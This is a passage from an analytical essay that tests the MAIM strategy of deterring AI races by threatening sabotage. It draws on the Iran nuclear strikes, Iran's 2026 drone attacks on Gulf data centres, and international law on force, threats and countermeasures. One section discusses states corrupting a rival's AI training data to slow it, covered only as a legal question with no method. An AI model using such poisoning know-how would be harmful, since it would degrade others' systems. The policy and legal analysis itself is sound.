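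Inspectors had been shut out of the damaged sites since the first war, and the second war shut them out of almost everything else. The IAEA stopped all its fieldwork in Iran in February 2026 and resumed only around the start of June, with a routine inspection of the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. It returned there in September. In a June statement to the IAEA's board, Grossi said the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning that it could no longer trace the material from one inspection to the next.

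Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the request for access was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Washington made that suspicion more plausible by offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times, Iran complained that the money might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised extra efforts to protect confidential information. Iran has obvious reasons to hide things, but its objection has some merit, because an honest report on what survived at Isfahan would also show Israel what to bomb next.

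Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but could leave with three months' notice. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reports that members of parliament have registered ten proposals for withdrawal. In November, the head of parliament's security committee said parliament would pass a bill quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran has also argued that it does not owe the IAEA full monitoring while it is under threat of American attack. This lets it stay in the treaty while withholding much of the monitoring that reassures other states.

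Iran still officially rejects nuclear weapons. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that its policy follows Khamenei's religious decree against weapons of mass destruction. Critics never much trusted the decree, but if it did restrain anyone, the attackers removed the person with the most authority to uphold it when they killed Khamenei.

Iraq set up a secret weapons programme within three months of losing Osirak. There is no public evidence that Iran has done the same in a year and a half, but the inspectors best placed to notice such a programme are no longer in the country. If Iran has held back, fear of another attack may be one reason.

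### How other governments and the UN reacted

In 1981 the United States joined the other members of the Security Council in condemning Israel, but this time it was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution against itself. Russia and China condemned the American strikes in June 2025 (Euronews, *US defends strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at UNSC*, 2025). In 2026 the Council passed a resolution condemning Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states. Its members disagree about whether the Council should still deal with Iran's nuclear programme. China and Russia tried to keep it off the agenda, arguing that the resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal had expired in October 2025 (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, meeting transcript).

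**European states.** Britain, France and Germany concentrated on Iran's obligations. On 9 September 2026 they and the United States persuaded the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. According to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), 23 members voted in favour, three voted against and eight abstained. As with Syria in 2011, the board reported the country that had been bombed. The vote did not authorise force, and Russia and China can block new sanctions.

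In a post quoted in Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*, Gharibabadi complained that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. He had a point about the bombed sites. His complaint applies less well to the other ground for the referral, Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces, which is reported in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That dispute began years before the bombing. European governments could press Iran over it without saying whether they approved of the strikes, and I would not read their votes as approval.

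**Gulf states.** Before the 2026 war, Qatar and others warned that it could severely harm the region. It did, and much of the harm fell on them. Iran struck several of its neighbours, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain, which had not chosen the war, then attacked Iran. On 17 May a drone damaged the electricity supply of the Barakah nuclear power plant in the Emirates, which had to switch to diesel generators. Qatar continued to mediate.

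**The Global South.** Developing countries did not act as a bloc. Venezuela spoke for several countries at the IAEA in November 2025, and Iran associated itself with the statement (Najafi 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). Many governments condemned the attack of February 2026, but only Niger joined Russia and China in opposing the referral that year. The eight abstentions are hard to interpret, because a government could dislike both the bombing and Iran's treatment of inspectors.

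**UN officials.** The secretary-general, António Guterres, condemned the American and Israeli strikes of 2026. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", but he avoided singling out the attackers and in the same speech pressed Iran to cooperate. He needs Iran to let his inspectors in and the Western members to support his agency, which may explain his caution. Iran was not satisfied. It asked the IAEA's General Conference to consider banning attacks on safeguarded facilities, as NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* describes.

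Russia and China, Iran's most powerful partners, limited their help. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* cites several reports that they gave Iran intelligence for targeting American forces. Trump played this down, saying that real involvement "would mean shooting".

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The strikes on Iran resumed in 2026. The comparison supports their forecast that a frightened state will attack a dangerous project before it is finished, without waiting for the Security Council or for proof that the other side has decided to build a weapon.

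The Iranian case gives less support to the idea that such threats deter. After Osirak, Al Kibar and Stuxnet, Iran had good reason to expect an attack, but it enriched uranium to 60% anyway. A defender of MAIM could reply that Iran stopped short of a bomb, perhaps because of the danger, but if so, its restraint did not prevent the strikes. An AI developer that stopped just before a recursion would have everything it needed to start one, and a nervous rival might attack it as Israel and the United States attacked Iran.

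Iran was also a far weaker opponent than China would be. It had no nuclear weapons, and it could not protect its most important sites or even its supreme leader. It still closed a vital shipping route and set off a worldwide fuel crisis. The US Defense Department put its military costs at $48.3 billion by November 2026. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in that month's congressional elections, according to the Arms Control Association. A president considering an attack on a Chinese data centre would have to expect higher military costs and greater economic and political damage.

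An attack on an AI project would also differ legally. Iran had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, so other governments could criticize its conduct without discussing the bombing. No treaty forbids China or the United States to train a powerful AI model. If one bombed the other's data centre, allies would have no broken promise to criticize and would have to take a position on the attack itself. MIRI's draft treaty would change that, but only for states that joined.

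The attackers knew from years of inspections where Iran's uranium was and how much there was, to within a fraction of a kilogram, but they still don't know what happened to it. A government attacking a rival's AI project would probably start with much worse information and have a harder target to trace, since Iran can only move its uranium, while a developer can also copy a model's weights.

Inspections did not protect Iran from attack, just as they had not protected Iraq, and this time the bombing nearly ended the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that Iran is still at war and that they want the threat to produce transparency before anyone attacks, but it is hard to keep a threat believable without sometimes attacking.

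The United States and Israel were also able to attack more than once. The first strikes left the problem unsolved, so the two countries fought a second, larger war eight months later, and by December 2026 Trump was talking about a third round. They could do this because Iran was unable to deter a second attack. A nuclear power might be able to, so a strike on its AI project would have to succeed the first time.

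## Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

During the 2026 war over its nuclear programme, Iran attacked data centres in neighbouring countries. Its drones damaged three of Amazon's, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), this was the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

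The strikes were wartime attacks on ordinary cloud services, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a frontier AI project. They are useful here as evidence of how exposed large data centres are and who bears the losses from an attack.

### The damage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to companies and governments. It divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres that can take over from each other after a fire or a power cut. The UAE and Bahrain regions had three zones each.

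According to AWS's public status log, "objects" struck a data centre in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, the day after the war began, and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators. About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone and one Bahrain zone lost power within minutes of each other. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that another had struck near one in Bahrain. Water from the firefighting added to the damage.

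Hendrycks and colleagues described data centres as vulnerable to hypersonic missiles. Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf with Shahed 136 drones, which are slow and cheap, and in Bahrain a drone caused damage without hitting the data centre directly.

AWS repeatedly extended its estimate of the recovery time, from hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March and several months on 30 April. Bahrain had lost a second zone in April, which made the whole region unavailable. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. Some customers have therefore lost data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

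Spare zones protect customers well against accidents. If each of three zones had, hypothetically, a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least two failing in the same year would be about 0.03%. But an enemy that can hit one zone can probably hit the next, so the failures are no longer independent. AWS's main storage service kept working normally after the first UAE zone went down, but began to fail when the second did. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how the loss of both zones made standard recovery plans fail.

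Most customers could nevertheless resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The drones did far more lasting damage to the buildings than to the services running in them. A similar strike would probably delay a frontier AI project longer than these strikes delayed most of Amazon's customers, because a bank's app can run on spare servers in Europe, while a large training run would need another very large cluster of AI chips.

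### Who lost service

AWS said the damaged facilities supported businesses, financial institutions and government bodies (The National, 2026). People in the UAE could not open some banking and food-delivery apps.

The outage also disrupted software companies that rent computing from AWS. Customers of the data company Snowflake in the UAE region had trouble signing in and running queries. Grafana's *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026) records that the company's monitoring service there failed completely. A month after the first strike, Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) still gave no date for restoring the company's service there, which manages traffic between programs. Businesses that bought software from these companies might not have known that they depended on a data centre in the UAE.

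Amazon bore part of the cost by waiving its customers' March charges, which *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026) puts at an estimated $150 million. It later suspended billing in both regions. Waiving charges doesn't make up for customers' lost data or sales. Commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so data centre owners without separate war cover would probably have to pay for repairs themselves.

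Iran claimed that the data centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. It did not accuse the host states, which had not started the war, of developing any system that it wanted to stop. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran had broader aims, which were to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defences. Iran could achieve both regardless of what the servers were doing.

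### The threat against Stargate

Iran soon began naming targets in advance. By 20 March, it had labelled sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which had claimed the Amazon strikes, then listed 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that these included Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati AI company G42.

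In early April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened Stargate UAE, an unfinished AI campus in Abu Dhabi that those four companies are building with OpenAI and SoftBank. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes him as promising its "complete and utter annihilation". Reuters, cited by TechSpot, estimates that the first stage could hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips. The wider campus could eventually reach five gigawatts, nearly five times the capacity of the largest site on Epoch AI's list.

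Zolfaghari threatened that Iran would attack the Stargate campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, a condition unrelated to AI. This is a problem for MAIM, because data centres left exposed to rivals are also exposed to any government that wants to punish their owners or hosts for something else.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, finds that Iran's bombardment itself began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain. The law of armed conflict therefore applied to the strikes, whether or not Iran had a right to use force against those countries.

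Under the law of armed conflict, every building is either a civilian object or a military objective. A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The test depends on how armed forces use or will use that particular building, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. A data centre that processes military intelligence would qualify, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel files would not. Backups elsewhere don't protect a building that meets the test, although they reduce the advantage an attacker can claim.

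An attacker unsure whether a building is a military target has to presume it is civilian. Iranian state television said the Guard attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in enemy operations. That would be no defence, because an attacker has to establish a target's role before striking it. Nobody has published evidence that any armed force was using these buildings. American rules generally keep US military data inside the United States or on military premises, which makes it less likely that the US military used the Gulf sites for sensitive work.

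Commentators drew different conclusions from the same limited evidence. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. The more cautious analysis in Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using the data centres or was almost certain to use them, but that too little is public for a final verdict.

They also disagree about buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. Moffet and Travers think that bombing one risks being indiscriminate, because an explosion cannot hit only the military servers. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as one target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that the building can be a target, but wants the attacker to weigh the harm to its civilian parts.

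This matters for the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. As Just Security explains the two positions, they count different things:

| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to civilian servers in the building | Does not count | Counts |
| Loss of the civilian data on them | Does not count | Disputed |
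| Injury to people, or damage to nearby civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Patients harmed because a hospital lost its systems | Counts | Counts |
| Customers unable to reach their bank accounts | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm, such as hunger | Same |

The outages that ordinary people in the UAE noticed most would therefore count for little or nothing. Moffet and Travers take a broader view of civilian harm, including disruption to the software that runs transport, water and electricity. Even the harm to patients counts only if the attacker could have foreseen it, and outsiders can rarely find out which services a data centre hosts.

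The American view would permit more attacks on American data centres if other countries adopted it. On 5 March, US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. SMEX, a digital rights group, says one of them was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. If so, the case for treating it as a military objective is stronger than Iran's case for striking Amazon's data centres, but there is just as little public evidence for it.

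Strikes on MAIM's targets would be hard to justify under this law. A preventive strike on a foreign AI project would begin an armed conflict, so the attacker would have to show that the project was a military objective. That might be possible for a laboratory run by an army, but it would be much harder for a private company whose model the army might use one day, because a future military use counts only if it is almost certain. The case would be weakest for a strike motivated by fear of losing control of AI, because destroying a system that might escape its makers' control could save many lives but would not obviously bring a military advantage over anyone.

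### Moving, burying and defending

AWS advised its customers to leave the region and suggested the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific instead. It says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and remains committed to both countries.

In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data centre project, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* identifies the project as Stargate. The government was considering spreading the facilities across the country, putting some underground, using blast-resistant concrete, and installing interceptors against drones and missiles, but had not announced a decision.

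UNIDIR points out that companies design data centres as commercial buildings and plan for hackers and natural disasters, but not for armed attack. It wants governments and companies to settle who is responsible for which risks. Many of the legal commentators' suggestions concern separating military computing from civilian data centres. Moffet and Travers argue that states have a duty to keep the two physically apart, while Just Security says the duty extends only to what is feasible. South Korea already has a separate defence data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained units for the Pentagon that can run separately from civilian services.

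### What this means for MAIM

The strikes support MAIM's claim that data centres are easy to hit and hard to repair. They also give owners and host governments a strong reason to make the sites less exposed.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that fortifying a data centre would look like a bid for dominance. The UAE has a simpler reason to fortify, since Iran has bombed data centres there and threatened the country's largest AI project by name. If many governments bury their data centres for fear of drones, a bunker will no longer be good evidence that its owner is racing to superintelligence. A rival that still treated it as evidence could attack a country that was only protecting itself from somebody else.

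States could perhaps agree to allow some defences and forbid others. Interceptors that stop cheap drones would protect data centres from Iran or an armed group, but a superpower could still hit them with better missiles, so the vulnerability MAIM depends on would remain. Deep bunkers and widely scattered sites, both of which the UAE is considering, would not preserve that vulnerability because they hinder every attacker.

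MAIM also depends on being able to attack dangerous AI projects without disrupting civilian services. Hendrycks wants new AI data centres built far from cities. This would protect city residents from the explosion if a site were attacked, but cloud customers would still lose service, because they can be anywhere, including other countries. Even if inspectors could tell an attacker that half of a site was training a forbidden model, a missile would destroy the other half as well.

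A site used only for frontier training would solve much of this problem. Destroying it would cut off few outsiders, and a rival would have less excuse for hitting anything else. But companies have commercial reasons to run training and customer services on the same site, and fear of sabotage would be another reason. If the site also held servers for hospitals and banks, attacking it would be more politically damaging, even if those servers did not count under the American view of the law.

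American companies are also building some of their largest AI sites abroad. If OpenAI trained a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi, a Chinese strike on the campus would be an attack on the UAE as well as on an American project. Beijing would then be in conflict with a government that might have had no say in the research and could not have stopped it by agreeing to terms with China.

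## Whether force without Security Council approval could be lawful or legitimate

In 1945 the drafters of the UN Charter took the decision to go to war away from individual governments and gave it to the Security Council. A government that attacked a rival's AI project without the Council's approval would have to justify the attack under one of the Charter's few exceptions, or argue that it was legitimate even though it was illegal.

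### What the Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, set out the exceptions in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Security Council may authorize military action, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Defensive force must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Council immediately.

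Read literally, Article 51 would make a state wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. Lawyers who reject that reading usually start with the *Caroline*, a steamboat that supplied Canadian rebels. In 1837 a British force crossed into the United States and destroyed the boat. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

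Modern versions are a little looser. In 2004 the United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change accepted that a state may act first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it, and the response is proportionate. The Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations by an international group of legal experts, goes further. Most of the group would let a state strike once an enemy is clearly committed to attacking and the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Some governments recognize no right to act before an attack begins, and the Court has never settled the question.

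The panel took a much stricter view of using force against dangers that might arise later. Its example was a state that acquires the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. This is closer to the AI case than an army massing at a border is. The panel concluded that a government with good evidence for preventive force should take that evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorize force, the panel reasoned, there would by definition be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. It rejected a right to act alone because "[a]llowing one to so act is to allow all."

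The panel thought the Council could authorize preventive force even against a distant threat, so the Council could lawfully approve an air strike on a data centre years before anyone completed a superintelligence. But a government that carried out the same strike without the Council's approval would probably break the Charter, as the Council found Israel had done at Osirak.

### From spying to air strikes

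The measures on MAIM's escalation ladder raise different legal problems:

| Measure | Is it a use of force? | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a developer | No | Some lawyers consider it a breach of sovereignty |
| Spoiling a training run with software | Probably not | It may breach sovereignty or be unlawful intervention |
| A cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably, if the damage is serious | It may give the target a right of self-defence |
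| Bombing a data centre | Yes | The attacker needs Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence |
| Bombing assets unrelated to AI as punishment | Yes | The Court notes that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful |

Refusing to sell chips is easier to defend legally than any of these. In 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo against Nicaragua as a breach of the rule against intervention.

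The Tallinn Manual sets out a widely used test for state cyberattacks, although an opinion article in The National (2026) calls them a legal grey area. Under this test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as force. Stuxnet probably meets the test, assuming it did break about 1,000 centrifuges. Some of the Manual's experts thought it was also an armed attack, the more serious category that triggers the right of self-defence. Yet no state has claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force, according to *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute article by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen. Iran had the best reason to make the claim, but its officials were playing down the damage.

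If a saboteur disabled a data centre's cooling and ruined 10,000 H100 chips, the loss would be about $310 million at the price MIRI uses in its draft treaty. The case for calling this force would be at least as strong as for Stuxnet. If the saboteur instead deleted a model that had cost $310 million to train, the developer would lose the same amount, but nothing physical would break. Lawyers disagree about whether causing such a loss can count as force. Shutting down a power plant would be easier to classify as force if people died as a result.

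Corn and Jensen consider how the United States might corrupt Chinese AI developers' training data. They think this would rarely be a use of force, and that carefully designed operations could slow Chinese AI without breaking international law. They stress that they are not recommending it. Their conclusion is plausible for a small operation that makes a data set slightly worse, but an attack that disabled a country's leading AI project would be harder to defend.

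Sabotage that falls short of force can still be unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that whether sabotage is coercive depends heavily on the outcome the saboteur intends. If the United States corrupts data to dictate what China does, it may be coercing China.

A secret operation that only delays a training run involves no demand on the Chinese government. If Washington announces that the sabotage will continue until China gives up a recursion, it is openly trying to control a Chinese decision. This is a problem for MAIM because the announcement that would give the sabotage its deterrent effect would also make it easier to call coercive.

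States also disagree about whether a cyber operation can break the law merely by violating sovereignty. France has said that it can, even without coercion. Britain has denied that there is a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, so the two countries could disagree about whether the same covert sabotage was lawful. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) quotes a US Defense Department lawyer who said that infringements of sovereignty in cyberspace do not necessarily break international law.

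Bombing a data centre is indisputably a use of force. If it is also an armed attack, the country that owns the site can use necessary and proportionate force to defend itself, and its allies can help. The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force, however small, can justify self-defence. By that standard, China might be entitled to answer even a serious cyberattack with force.

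### Can sabotage answer a wrong?

A saboteur might admit to breaching another state's sovereignty but defend the breach as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to press that state to stop its own unlawful act. A countermeasure must be proportionate and may not involve force, and a demand to stop should normally come first.

A state can resort to self-defence or countermeasures only if the rival has broken a rule. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. Lubin argues that existing law does little to regulate the development of military technology in peacetime. Corn and Jensen conclude that Chinese AI research is very unlikely to be an armed attack, and that in most cases it is not unlawful intervention either. If they are right, self-defence would be unavailable, and countermeasures usually would be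 too.

A government that fears loss of control may have a better argument. States have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. If a state let a laboratory begin recursive self-improvement with no credible way to control the result, others could say it had broken that duty even if no one had yet been hurt. They could demand a halt and, if the state refused, interrupt the project without using force. The rules on countermeasures favour steps that a state can later reverse, so cutting off a site's network connection would be easier to justify than deleting its model.

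This argument would not help a government that feared only domination by a rival, because a rival that supervised its AI carefully could become far more powerful without breaching its duty to prevent harm.

States can also plead necessity, which does not require an earlier wrong by the other state but cannot excuse an unlawful use of force. The saboteur would have to show that breaking a rule was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube, the Court said that even a distant danger could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Few people could claim that much certainty about the danger from superintelligence. The saboteur must also avoid seriously damaging the other state's essential interests, so necessity might excuse a short interruption more easily than the destruction of a national AI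 project.

### Is the threat itself unlawful?

MAIM relies mainly on threats, so the ban on threatening force matters at least as much as the ban on using it. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. One of its examples is a threat meant to make another state follow or not follow "certain political or economic paths". If the United States warned that it would bomb any Chinese data centre that began a recursion, the warning would fit this example closely and would be lawful only if the bombing itself were lawful.

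Nuclear deterrence is easier to justify under this rule. A nuclear power can say that it would use its weapons only to defend itself against an armed attack, and the Court was willing to judge such a policy by whether the planned use would be necessary and proportionate. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first at a country that has attacked nobody, so the comparison with MAD gives MAIM little legal support.

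The only threats Article 2(4) covers are threats of force, so a state could threaten to steal a model or spoil a training run without breaching it, provided the operation would stay below the threshold of force. Such a threat might still be coercive intervention.

The law on threats is also weak in practice. Lubin cites the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who considers it poorly developed except for the most blatant cases. If a government says only that it is keeping all its options open, it is hard to prove that it has made a threat. The clear escalation ladders that Hendrycks and colleagues want would make threats less ambiguous, but would also make a threat of unlawful attack easier to recognize as illegal.

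### The last chance to act

Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to regard a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. A lawyer could use this to argue that imminence should be redefined to mean the last chance to act, even if the attack itself was still years away. If superintelligence could overcome any defence, a state that waited for an attack would no longer be able to defend itself.

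This argument points to a weakness in the UN panel's reasoning. The panel assumed that a threat that was not imminent left time for other strategies, but the last chance to prevent a harm can come well before the harm itself. A rival might start a recursion in March, become too strong to stop by June, and not use its power against anyone for years. No attack would be imminent in March, but by June it would be too late for deterrence or a second appeal to the Council.

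The Tallinn Manual already allows a state to act at its last chance to defend itself, but only against an enemy that is clearly committed to attacking. The UN panel also wanted evidence of both capability and specific intent before the Council approved preventive force. An AI developer may have no plan to attack anybody, and its government may not have decided what to do with the finished system. A state that acted without evidence of intent would be defending itself against a rival's future strength rather than an attack.

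A runaway AI could do harm that no government wanted, so the danger would not depend on a government's intent. But that harm would be an accident rather than an armed attack by a state. Legally, it would look more like a reckless experiment with a virus than an invasion. Other states might have a good claim that the country that built the AI had failed in its duty of care, but that would not entitle them to bomb that country.

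A government would also struggle to recognize its last chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opportunity to stop a project has a 10% chance of disappearing each month. If the government attacks now because it thinks this is its last chance, it will usually be wrong, since there is a 90% chance that it could still act a month later. But if it waits a year, there is about a 72% chance that the opportunity will be gone. Its fear of waiting is reasonable, but a legal rule based on that fear would permit an attack in almost any month.

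The United States has relied on similar reasoning before. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) reports that the Bush administration argued in 2002 that waiting for threats to materialize fully would mean waiting too long, and that inaction became riskier as the threat grew. The administration also said it was ready to act alone if the cause was just. Lango, a philosopher who writes on just war, observes that it was judging from its own standpoint whether the cause was just. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's authorization and did not find the weapons stockpiles it had gone to destroy.

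A last-chance rule would have to apply to everyone. If the United States and China were both close to a recursion, each could claim that it was attacking in self-defence because this was its last chance to defend itself. The law would then no longer help other governments decide which was the aggressor.

Supporters of the last-chance view can cite part of the Court's 1996 opinion. The judges split seven to seven, and with the president's casting vote the Court declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. This suggests that judges are reluctant to tell a state to accept its own destruction. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use once it has the right to defend itself, and did not say that the right begins any earlier.

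Norms might still shift in favour of sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, since international law partly depends on what states do and accept as lawful. But most lawyers think states cannot set aside the ban on aggression by ordinary custom or agreement. A few successful attacks would not be enough to change the ban, especially if the attackers kept claiming, as the United States did over Iran, to be acting within the existing rules.

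### Can a treaty permit attacks on outsiders?

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website permits attacks even on countries that never join. But a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that consent to it, so a country that had not joined would not breach it by training a forbidden model.

The members also cannot give themselves a wider right to use force against others than the Charter allows, because under Article 103 Charter obligations override those under other treaties. Otherwise, any group of allies could make a war legal by signing an agreement that permitted it.

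A widely supported treaty could still indirectly affect states that had not joined it. If nearly every government agreed that training AI above a certain limit was reckless, it would be easier to argue that a non-member that exceeded the limit had failed in its duty to prevent harm. That failure might justify countermeasures short of force.

The treaty's members would need the Security Council's authorization for air strikes. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, as it did in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to take measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. It could adopt the treaty's training limits in the same way and authorize force against countries that broke them. Even with US and Chinese support, the resolution would need enough votes from other members and no veto from Britain, France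 or Russia.

The treaty makes an appeal to the Security Council optional, but its drafters could require one whenever there is time. If a small country were building a large data centre, there would usually be months to hold a vote, and the treaty's supporters might well get authorization unless a permanent member protected that country.

### Illegal but legitimate

An attack can be illegal and still be judged legitimate. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over the persecution of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, without the authorization of the Security Council, where Russia and China would have blocked it. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo concluded the following year that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the bombing had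 freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

A government that attacked an AI project would have a weaker case for the same verdict. The abuses in Kosovo were already happening, and refugees could describe them, whereas an attacker worried about superintelligence would be relying on a forecast. NATO's 19 members had also agreed to the bombing, and two days after it began the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution against it by 12 votes to three. A single state sabotaging a rival in secret would have no comparable evidence that others accepted its judgement.

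The UN panel proposed five tests of legitimacy for any use of force. The threat should be serious enough, the main purpose should be to stop it, other options should have failed, the force should be the minimum necessary, and acting should be unlikely to make things worse. MAIM does best on the first test if *Superintelligence Strategy* is right about the threat from superintelligence. A state racing to build its own will have trouble with the second, since attacking a competitor also improves its position. The last test is especially hard to pass against a nuclear power, because even a successful strike could start a war that kills millions.

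### Answering for an attack

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) argue that preventive war can be justified, but only if the decision is made under rules that protect vulnerable countries and hold governments accountable.

Under their scheme, a state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body evaluate the attack afterwards. That body would check whether the state's claims had been accurate and its force proportionate. The attacker would face sanctions if the attack proved unjustified, and the states that had opposed it could face sanctions if it proved justified, so both sides would have a reason to avoid careless claims.

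Powerful states might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that they could place assets in escrow before the attack, as in the 1981 settlement of the US–Iran hostage crisis. An attacker with a permanent seat might also try to veto the review. To prevent this, the Council could decide beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural matters, which need only nine votes and cannot be vetoed. Buchanan and Keohane again argue in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), their reply to the philosopher Steven Lee, that preventive force could be justified if the decision came through an appropriate institutional process.

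| Buchanan and Keohane's requirement | MAIM | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with a diverse group of states before any attack | None | Partly met: members accept general rules, but do not approve each attack |
| Evidence presented to the Security Council first | Not required | Optional |
| An impartial review afterwards | None | Weak in the book version; the November version lets the United States or China block a finding |
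| Sanctions for an unjustified attack | None | Possible, but compensation is not among the listed penalties |
| Sanctions for wrongly opposing a justified attack | None | None specified |

MAIM does badly on these requirements because it leaves the decision to the saboteur, who may never have to explain a covert attack to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues do want states to discuss red lines and allow inspections, which would give outsiders more to judge an attack by. The draft treaty does better because it requires a public statement and a review. It could meet more of the requirements if an attacker had to leave the room while the council discussed its case, and if members set aside money for compensation in advance.

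Even a complete version of the scheme would be hard to apply to AI. If enough records survived an attack, reviewers might establish whether a developer had been training a forbidden model. They could not easily establish whether the model would have become a superintelligence or what its owner would have done with it, so they would have to judge the attacker's forecast using a forecast of their own.

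Penalizing opponents of an attack could be even harder. If China prevented an attack on its own project and then gained overwhelming power, no review body could penalize it for having been wrong. If China lost control of the system, the review body might no longer exist.

### Vetoes for the states being restrained

Defenders of unilateral action have a strong argument against requiring the Council's approval for every attack. The United States and China are among the countries most likely to build superintelligence, and either can veto a Council resolution. The veto would therefore protect the states that other governments most needed to restrain, while smaller countries remained exposed. The panel saw no practical way to remove the veto, and it asked the permanent members to give it up only in cases of genocide and large-scale human rights abuses.

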